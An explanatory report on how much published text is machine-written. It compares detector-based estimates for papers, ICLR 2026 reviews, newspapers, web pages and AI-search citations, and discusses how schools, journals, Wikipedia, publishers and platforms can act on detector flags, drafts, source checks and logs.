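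Surveys of researchers give different answers depending on what they ask, so they don't settle how much published text is machine-written. Gray cites one from early 2024 in which 9 percent said they frequently used models for direct writing tasks. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a Wiley survey from mid-2025 in which more than 70 percent had used them for writing assistance, which includes copyediting and translation.

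The 2025 estimates also depend on a forecast of how people would have written without models, based on the trend from 2018 to 2022. In 2025, 95 percent of papers contain at least one word from one of Holzwarth and colleagues' lists. They estimate model use at 68 percent with this list, which implies that about 84 percent of papers would have contained such a word without models. If changes in people's own writing had raised that share to 88 percent, the estimate would drop to 58 percent. The true figure for 2025 is therefore uncertain by at least 10 points, though only a much larger change in human writing would bring the estimate near Gray's 10 percent.

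### Reviews at ICLR 2026

In November 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that a model had written some of the reviews of his ICLR paper and asked for help online. In response, Pangram checked all 75,800 reviews of the conference's 19,490 submissions, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that 15,899 reviews were fully AI-generated and that over half showed some AI involvement.

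Pangram used EditLens, which sorts texts into five levels from fully human to fully AI-generated. To check it, Emi ran it on the conference's 2022 reviews. It labelled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited and none as fully generated, so false positives on purely human reviews can't explain the 21 percent.

That check doesn't test whether EditLens can tell a heavily edited review from a generated one, because the 2022 reviews contained neither. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared EditLens with another detector on the reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers.

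| Category | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Human-written, then refined by a model | 32% | 61% |
| Human-written | 44% | 34% |

The detectors' estimates of how many reviews involved any AI differ by only 10 percentage points, but their estimates of how many were fully generated differ by a factor of almost five. Nobody knows which detector is closer to the truth, because the reviewers' own records are not available. The claim that most reviews involved AI is therefore better supported than the claim that a fifth were fully generated.

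Some outside evidence supports the higher count. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) searched 159,775 comments by ICLR authors and found 58 accusations that a review was AI-generated. Pangram had labelled 50 of those reviews as fully generated and 2 as fully human. But Pangram had published its results, so some authors may have looked up a review before complaining. Authors are also more likely to accuse a reviewer when the signs are obvious, such as invented citations, so these cases are little help in judging the ambiguous reviews on which the two detectors disagree.

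The 10.6 percent for ICLR 2024 is a share of sentences and includes heavily edited ones, while the later 21 percent is a share of whole reviews and leaves out edited ones. The two figures therefore don't show that AI use doubled.

### American newspapers

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1 percent of them, labelling 5.2 percent as AI-generated and 3.9 percent as a mix of human and AI passages. Some of the researchers work for Pangram.

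They did not correct this figure for the detector's errors, but they did check for false positives. Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces (0.1 percent) published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* before December 2022. At that false positive rate, the corrected figure would be 10 percent if Pangram catches 90 percent of the articles that used AI, and 18 percent if it catches half. The false positive rate could be higher for the formulaic weather and sports reports in local papers, but it would have to be many times higher to explain the result.

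AI use varied with newspaper size and type of article. Pangram flagged 1.7 percent of articles in newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent in smaller ones. At the three national newspapers, it flagged 4.6 percent of opinion pieces and 0.7 percent of other articles during the summer. Most of the flagged pieces in both groups were mixed. Outside contributors, such as politicians and executives, wrote many of the flagged opinion pieces.

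The detector flagged 8 percent of articles in English and 31 percent of those in other languages, mainly Spanish. Machine translation could have caused this difference by making human-written articles look AI-generated. Russell and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. Translation was far more likely to remove a flag than to add one, so it probably doesn't explain the higher rate, though the test used only one translation model.

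### Web pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful estimate for the web. It uses a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. Among pages with at least 500 characters of main text, it estimates that about 24 percent in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited.

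They ran an open version of Pangram on every page and Binoculars on those with English text. They estimated a separate false positive rate for each kind of page, using crawls from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text. They took true positive rates from test texts of known origin. They weighted the results to match the whole archive because they had deliberately oversampled sites that many others link to.

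The corrected share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It reached 33 percent for pages only in English and 17 percent for pages with no English. American newspapers show the reverse pattern, but their Spanish-language articles are hardly typical of the non-English web. The share was about 6 percent for .gov and .edu sites, compared with 30 percent for .com sites.

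Visokay and colleagues contrast their findings with the marketing firm Graphite's finding that the AI share of newly published English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. Both can be right, because most of the web is older than a year. Suppose 10 percent of all pages contain AI text, and each year new pages replace a fifth of the total. If half of the new pages contain AI text, the overall share rises to 18 percent in a year, even though the share among new pages hasn't changed. If detectors now miss more machine text, that could also explain part of Graphite's plateau.

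The same problem could affect the 24 percent figure. If people who write commercial pages often use humanizers, the detectors would miss more machine-written text on the real web than they did in tests, and the true share would be higher.

But readers don't see a random sample of the web. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) searched Bing for 2,000 titles of how-to articles and classified whole sites instead of pages. About 10 percent of the 10,232 sites it could assess were mostly machine-written, compared with 4.3 percent of random sites from Common Crawl. Part of the gap is due to the age of the random sites, which came from archives going back to 2020. Among random sites that Common Crawl first visited after ChatGPT's release, the share was 7.3 percent.

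### Sources cited by AI search engines

Machine-written pages also reach people through chatbots that search the web. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different sources, and they could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram labelled 16 percent of those as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The share was 28 percent for Copilot, 15 percent for Gemini, 9 percent for Perplexity and 7 percent for ChatGPT.

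The count leaves out sources that Pangram labelled only "possibly AI", so it probably misses much lightly edited text. It therefore can't be compared with the 24 percent for the whole web, and it doesn't show that these search engines avoid AI-written pages.

A corrected estimate depends heavily on how the detector's error rate was measured. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram in two ways. It correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts they had models write for the test, but it missed 31 percent of 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. The corrected share of AI-generated sources stays at 16 percent using the first result and rises to 23 percent using the second.

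Even the second calculation may be too low, because the researchers counted most articles with Pangram's "mixed" label as caught. If only the "highly likely" label counts, Pangram caught 55 percent of the 105 articles and flagged 15 percent of the cited sources, which gives a corrected share of about 28 percent. But nobody confirmed that a model wrote all 105 articles. If people wrote some of them, Pangram missed fewer machine texts than it seems, and the corrected share should be closer to 16 percent.

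## What schools, journals and publishers can rest on this evidence

Errors about single texts do little harm to an estimate for a whole collection, as long as researchers know how common they are. They matter much more when a teacher or an editor has to act on one text. How sure that person needs to be depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. Acting makes sense only if:

odds that the suspicion is right > harm of acting wrongly / harm of failing to act

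If a school considers punishing an honest student 20 times as bad as missing a cheat, it needs odds of more than 20 to 1 that the student cheated before it punishes them. In the earlier example with 100 machine-written essays among 1,000, a flag from a good detector gave odds of 10 to 1. Those odds are too low for punishment but high enough for a conversation with the student, which does far less harm if the suspicion is wrong.

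| Decision | Harm if the suspicion is wrong | Harm of a miss | Most useful evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charging a student with misconduct | A zero, a record or expulsion | An unearned grade | False sources, drafts, the student's own explanation |
| Rejecting a peer review | The loss of an expert's criticism | A verdict that no expert thought through | Mistakes about the paper |
| Deleting an encyclopedia article | Someone has to restore it | False information stays online | Leftover chatbot phrases, invented citations |
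| Labelling a newspaper article as AI-generated | Readers distrust a reporter's own work | Readers trust text that nobody checked | The newspaper's own records |
| Removing a coordinated set of posts | Real people lose their voice | A few people pass for a crowd | Account and timing data |
| Excluding a page from training data | One page fewer | Slightly more machine text | A detector score |

### Charging a student with misconduct

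Many universities require only that misconduct is more likely than not. This standard treats wrongly punishing a student and wrongly clearing one as equally bad, so odds of 10 to 1 would easily meet it. There are still two good reasons not to punish a student for a flag alone. First, the odds depend on error rates and on how common cheating is, and nobody has measured either for that class. Second, a flag concerns only the wording, while a school that charges a student must show which rule the student broke. Palmer (2026), in *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?*, reports that academics still don't agree on where acceptable AI help ends and dishonesty begins.

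A case at Adelphi University in New York shows how a charge of AI use can fail. In November 2024, a professor gave a first-year student's history essay a zero after Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that also offers AI detection, scored it as 100 percent AI-generated. Three days later, the student met the professor and denied using AI to write the essay, but the professor reported him the same day. The student sent the university results from two other detectors, which put the chance of AI writing at 0 percent. The university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal. A second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion, according to Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026).

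In January 2026, more than fourteen months after the zero, a court annulled the finding (Marber 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). The university lost partly because it ignored the two contrary results, did not let the student bring an adviser, and let the same officer decide both the case and the appeal. The judge also held that a later email from the professor undermined the charge. That reason seems weaker, because the professor encouraged the student to contest the finding but did not clearly withdraw the accusation. The judge did not decide whether Turnitin is reliable or who wrote the essay.

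Comparing detector scores of 100 and 0 percent could not have settled the dispute, because a score comes without reasons that anyone can examine. The student had worked on the essay with a tutor from a university support programme, and the tutor's account would have been more useful than a score from a fourth detector.

The University of Minnesota won a similar dispute without relying on a detector. It expelled a doctoral student over an eight-hour exam that prohibited AI tools. The graders thought his answers didn't match his earlier writing and compared them with ChatGPT's, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025). The student denied the charge in a 35-page response. After a hearing where he had an advocate and could question witnesses, the panel voted five to zero against him (State of Minnesota, *Haishan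 Yang vs University of Minnesota*). Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the panel trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and gave irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony as further reasons. A state appeals court upheld the expulsion in February 2026.

The court asked whether the panel had substantial evidence, which requires less than showing that the graders were right. Experience with AI text doesn't guarantee that graders are right. In the test by Russell and colleagues, one experienced reader wrongly flagged many human-written texts as AI. A resemblance to ChatGPT's answers is also weak evidence unless other students' answers resemble them less, since good answers to the same exam question have much in common.

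The evidence in a Dubai case was easier to verify. In *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme*, Ali describes a law student whose university dismissed him over his thesis. The student argued that AI detectors are unreliable. In October 2026, Dubai's Court of Cassation said this did not invalidate the other evidence, because an expert had found that the thesis cited court rulings that did not exist or that the student had presented incorrectly. Anyone can look up a ruling, and citing an invented one in a law thesis is a serious fault whether a person or a model invented it.

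Some students clear their names without going to court. A student at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed an F, according to Wallace's *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (2026). Students who sue may also have to attach their names to the accusation in public. A student who sued the University of Michigan over discipline for AI use could not do so as "Jane Doe", according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026).

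### Universities that dropped or kept detectors

Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detection in February 2026. Davis (2026) notes in a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, that the software checked 148,547 assessments in one semester. A false positive rate of 1 percent, the low end of Turnitin's estimate, would mean about 1,485 false flags. This figure is slightly too high because it counts every assessment as human-written.

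Davis also reports that 33 percent of the university's hearings on AI misuse from 2023 to 2025 ended in the student's favour because a detector result was the only evidence. This suggests that instructors often brought charges on a detector score alone, which university policy does not allow. It doesn't mean that a third of the accused students were innocent.

Davis lists six other American universities that have banned the software from misconduct cases, including Berkeley and Indiana. In Canada, the University of Waterloo announced the same step for September 2025 (*Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin*, 2025). A committee at Boise State advises even individual instructors not to use detectors, partly because the tools may create a culture of distrust (Boise State University's *AI Detection Tools and Position Statement*). But Sharkey (2026), in *AI Detectors in College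 Classrooms*, describes other colleges connecting Turnitin and Pangram to their course websites, where Pangram can scan every submission automatically.

Instructors at Washington State objected to the cancellation in a faculty forum post, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*. Some had used a flag only as a reason to look further, for example by comparing an essay with the student's earlier work. They pointed out that the university already prohibited cases based on a score alone, so the cancellation mainly took the tool away from people who used it properly. *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, from the law firm Steptoe, also recommends treating a flag as a lead to discuss with the student.

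The numbers partly support this position. If each of the 1,485 false flags led to a 15-minute check, the whole university would need about 370 hours for them. That is a lot of work, but it does much less harm than 1,485 misconduct charges.

The first argument against any use of AI detectors in discipline is that the accused can't examine the evidence. Goldbach (2026), who used to build plagiarism-detection tools, notes in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that a plagiarism case rests on a matching passage with a source and a date. An AI detector gives only a number. A flag may also prejudice the teacher who is supposed to look further. At Adelphi, the student received a zero before the conversation with the teacher.

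Waterloo and Boise State also cite bias against people whose first language isn't English. Newer detectors rarely flag unaided writing by mistake, which weakens this argument, but it still applies to students who use a model to translate or polish their work.

Detector flags also tend to direct inquiries at the wrong people, because detectors catch openly edited text far more often than humanized text. Karr and colleagues conclude that a score should be at most one input alongside drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation. But a school that asks for drafts only after a flag will rarely ask students who use a good humanizer.

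Random checks would help schools deal with machine-written essays. If a school picks 5 percent of all essays at random and asks the students to explain their work, a student who submits 20 machine-written essays has a 64 percent chance of being asked at least once, whichever humanizer they use. Teachers can add some essays that a detector flags to the random sample, if they are willing to accept a good explanation.

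### Peer reviews and submissions

If a conference discarded machine-written reviews, its choice of detector would greatly affect how many it discarded. EditLens put the share of fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 almost five times as high as Sem-Detect did. The difference probably includes many reviews in which a person found the flaws in a paper and a model wrote them up. If the conference discarded those reviews, authors would lose real criticism.

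An editor can compare the review with the paper instead of running a detector. A review that criticises an experiment the paper doesn't contain is useless even if a person wrote it. The editor also knows who the reviewer is and can ask them to explain a vague objection. This takes longer, but it addresses whether the criticism is sound, which is what the editor needs to know.

Judging by Karr and colleagues' sample, a theology journal that screened submissions with Pangram and questioned every flagged author would question about a quarter of the people whose work other journals had accepted. If the journal lets authors polish their language with a model, many of those it questioned would have broken no rule.

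### Deleting an encyclopedia article

Since August 2025, English Wikipedia editors have been able to nominate suspected machine-written articles for speedy deletion, which avoids a discussion that can take a week. Typical grounds are phrases from a chatbot's reply, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", and citations that are invented or unrelated to the subject. Other editors can confirm such evidence in minutes, so it is usually stronger than a detector score. Deleting an article also requires less certainty than a misconduct charge, because a mistaken deletion is easy to reverse.

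Wikipedia's speedy deletion catches only careless users. Ilyas Lebleu, a founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, called it a "band-aid" because less obvious cases still go through the ordinary deletion process.

In March 2026, the English Wikipedia went further and prohibited editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article content. They may still use a model to copyedit their own writing or to translate from another language's Wikipedia. This rule is much harder to enforce, because detectors often confuse copyediting with rewriting. But a rule can also work by guiding honest contributors. Since September 2026, the site's editing software has warned people who paste text containing metadata from a major chatbot, and a mistaken warning takes up only a few seconds of an editor's time.

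### What newspapers and publishers should disclose

A newspaper deciding whether to label its own article doesn't need a detector, because its staff can record how they produced it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises companies to document the human review that lets them omit the label under EU law, since an informal review is hard to prove later. The firm also warns that a provider's invisible watermark doesn't replace a visible label where the law requires one.

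Editors know less about articles from outside contributors, but they can ask contributors to state how they used AI and to supply their sources. A contributor could answer falsely, but that would give the newspaper a clear reason to act. The editor would have to prove only that the statement was false, and wouldn't need a general rule about how much AI is too much.

The United States has no general duty to disclose that ordinary content is AI-generated, according to Barnes & Thornburg, but a federal rule bans reviews attributed to people who don't exist. An investigator who shows that the supposed customer doesn't exist need not show that a model wrote the review.

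### Coordinated posts and training data

A social media platform that suspects a coordinated campaign can examine hundreds of posts together. If a detector with a 1 percent false positive rate flags 150 of 200 posts, and that rate holds for posts of that kind, false positives can explain only about two of the flags. The platform can then be confident that models wrote or edited many of the posts.

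The platform still wouldn't know whether the posts were coordinated. The 200 authors may be members of a migrants' association who each used a chatbot to improve their English. A campaign can also pay people to write every post by hand. Better evidence of coordination would be accounts created on the same day, shared logins or payments, and posts that appear in the same order every morning. The platform has this information, which would also justify removing a campaign written by humans.

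Filtering training data is the only use in the table for which a detector score may be enough. A developer may want to exclude machine text so that a new model doesn't learn the patterns of older ones. Suppose 24 percent of the pages in a million-page collection contain machine text. A filter with a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent would remove 7,600 human pages and reduce the share containing machine text to about 3 percent. If humanizers lowered the true positive rate to 50 percent, that share would still be about 14 percent.

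Losing 7,600 pages would hardly matter if the filter removed them at random, but it would be worse if most of them came from one group. For example, the filter might remove much of the writing in a small language because people who write in it often use translation software. The developer should therefore check which pages the filter removes as well as how many.

### Checking the work and the person responsible

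In many of these cases, the decision can depend on whether the content is sound and who answers for it. Ammar Ali, a legal consultant who commented on the Dubai case, takes this view of academic research, where he considers using AI acceptable but failing to check its output a threat to academic integrity. This approach also gives authors less reason to hide their use of AI. Palmer reports that fear of bias against AI discourages many academics from disclosing it.

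Checking sources takes the least effort of any method. A teacher can look up three references in a few minutes, and an editor can ask for the data behind a figure. These checks find false claims whether a person or a model wrote them, but a careful cheat will pass them.

An oral examination tests whether students understand what they submitted. The teacher can ask why they chose one source over another or what would change their conclusion. Examining 120 students for ten minutes each would take 20 hours. A nervous student may explain honest work badly. The exam may also miss a machine-written essay if a confident student studied it beforehand, though that student has at least learned the material.

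Origin still matters when writing is the skill a course teaches. A student who can explain her translated essay perfectly has not shown that she can write English. Davis recommends the University of Sydney's approach, which separates secure assessments, where students can't use AI without permission, from open ones, where the university doesn't try to exclude it. But Goldbach cites November 2026 research by England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE, which found that a significant proportion of assessments are still unsupervised. Students could complete many of them to a high standard with AI and little engagement of their own.

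The Washington State instructors pointed out that some online courses and writing-heavy programmes can't easily move their assessments into a supervised classroom.

### Measuring what a text adds

*Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much of a text's content a model could have produced from a short prompt. In its example, a reviewer finds specific flaws in a paper and has a model expand her notes into a full review. A detector would probably flag the review, although the criticism is hers.

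For a news article, the short prompt is the headline. The method then works as follows:

1. A model writes a reference article from the headline alone.
2. The model lists the facts in the real article and in the reference article.
3. It writes new articles of the same length from each list. Comparing these, instead of the originals, reduces the influence of the human author's style.
4. It calculates how probable the new articles are, given only the headline. If those based on the real article are significantly less probable, the software removes some facts from both lists and repeats the last two steps.

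score = share of the facts removed by the time the difference disappears

If an article has 20 facts and the difference disappears once the software has removed 14 of them, the score is 0.7. A score of 0 means the content was no more surprising than what the model would have written.

In a test with 100 news articles, the median score was 0.7 for the human articles and 0 for articles that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote from the same headlines. The average results hardly changed when the model translated the human articles into German or Korean and back. This is promising for people like the hydrologist, whose measurements would be new information in any language.

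The method doesn't remove style completely. Text from another model, or from Llama with a humanizer, looked more original than plain Llama text, although it contained little new information. Sharma and colleagues reduced this effect by having the model list facts in a stricter format, but by their figures, humanizing still moved the machine articles more than a third of the way toward the human ones.

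Scores for individual articles also depend on details of the procedure. The full version searches for the most surprising facts and removes them first, while a version that uses less computation removes facts in a fixed order. The correlation between their scores for human articles was only 0.27, where 1 would mean that both put the articles in the same order. The two versions would therefore often rank two articles differently by how much they add.

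A cheat could probably raise the score by asking a model for obscure details or by inventing a quotation, since the method measures surprise and doesn't check facts. The test didn't cover this, because its machine-written articles came from simple prompts. A reporter who copied new facts from a press release would also score well.

Honest students might get low scores, since school essays scored lower than news articles. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to students using fewer little-known facts. They warn against using a score as proof of authorship or to penalise anyone, because people can come up with ideas that a model would also produce. For peer review, they suggest that a conference could give authors a machine-written review first and ask human reviewers to find problems that it missed. The conference could then value a review for what it adds, even if a model helped to write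 it.

### Text that marks don't reach

Watermarks and labels mostly identify text from people who aren't trying to hide anything. Suppose members of the public send a government consultation 800 comments written with chatbots that watermark their text, and a lobbying firm sends 200 written with an open-weight model that doesn't. A perfect watermark check would flag all 800 comments from the public and none from the firm. If officials discarded the flagged comments, they would increase the firm's influence. Finding the firm would require the same kind of evidence as finding any other coordinated campaign.

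The EU's marking duty also doesn't cover text that AI agents send each other, though a mark would be of little use there. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's agent and accepts a terrible price. Both companies already know that models wrote the messages. The retailer needs to find out what instructions its agent had, what the other agent sent and what its own agent did next.

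Only logs can show this, so the retailer should keep them where the agent can't change them and record which person or system gave each instruction. Its logs would cover only its own side, so the two companies would have to compare records to establish why the supplier's agent made its offer. If the purchasing agent then writes a summary for a manager, a watermark could show that a model wrote it, but the manager would need the log to check its accuracy.

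Labels can also mislead people about text that has none. As labels become more familiar, readers may find it more natural to assume that unlabelled text is human work. Suppose 300 of 1,000 online articles are machine-written and half of those carry a visible label. Of the 850 unlabelled articles, 150, or about 18 percent, are machine-written. A missing label should therefore lower a reader's estimate of the chance that an article is machine-written from 30 to 18 percent, but a reader who takes every unlabelled article for human work will be wrong about more than one in six.
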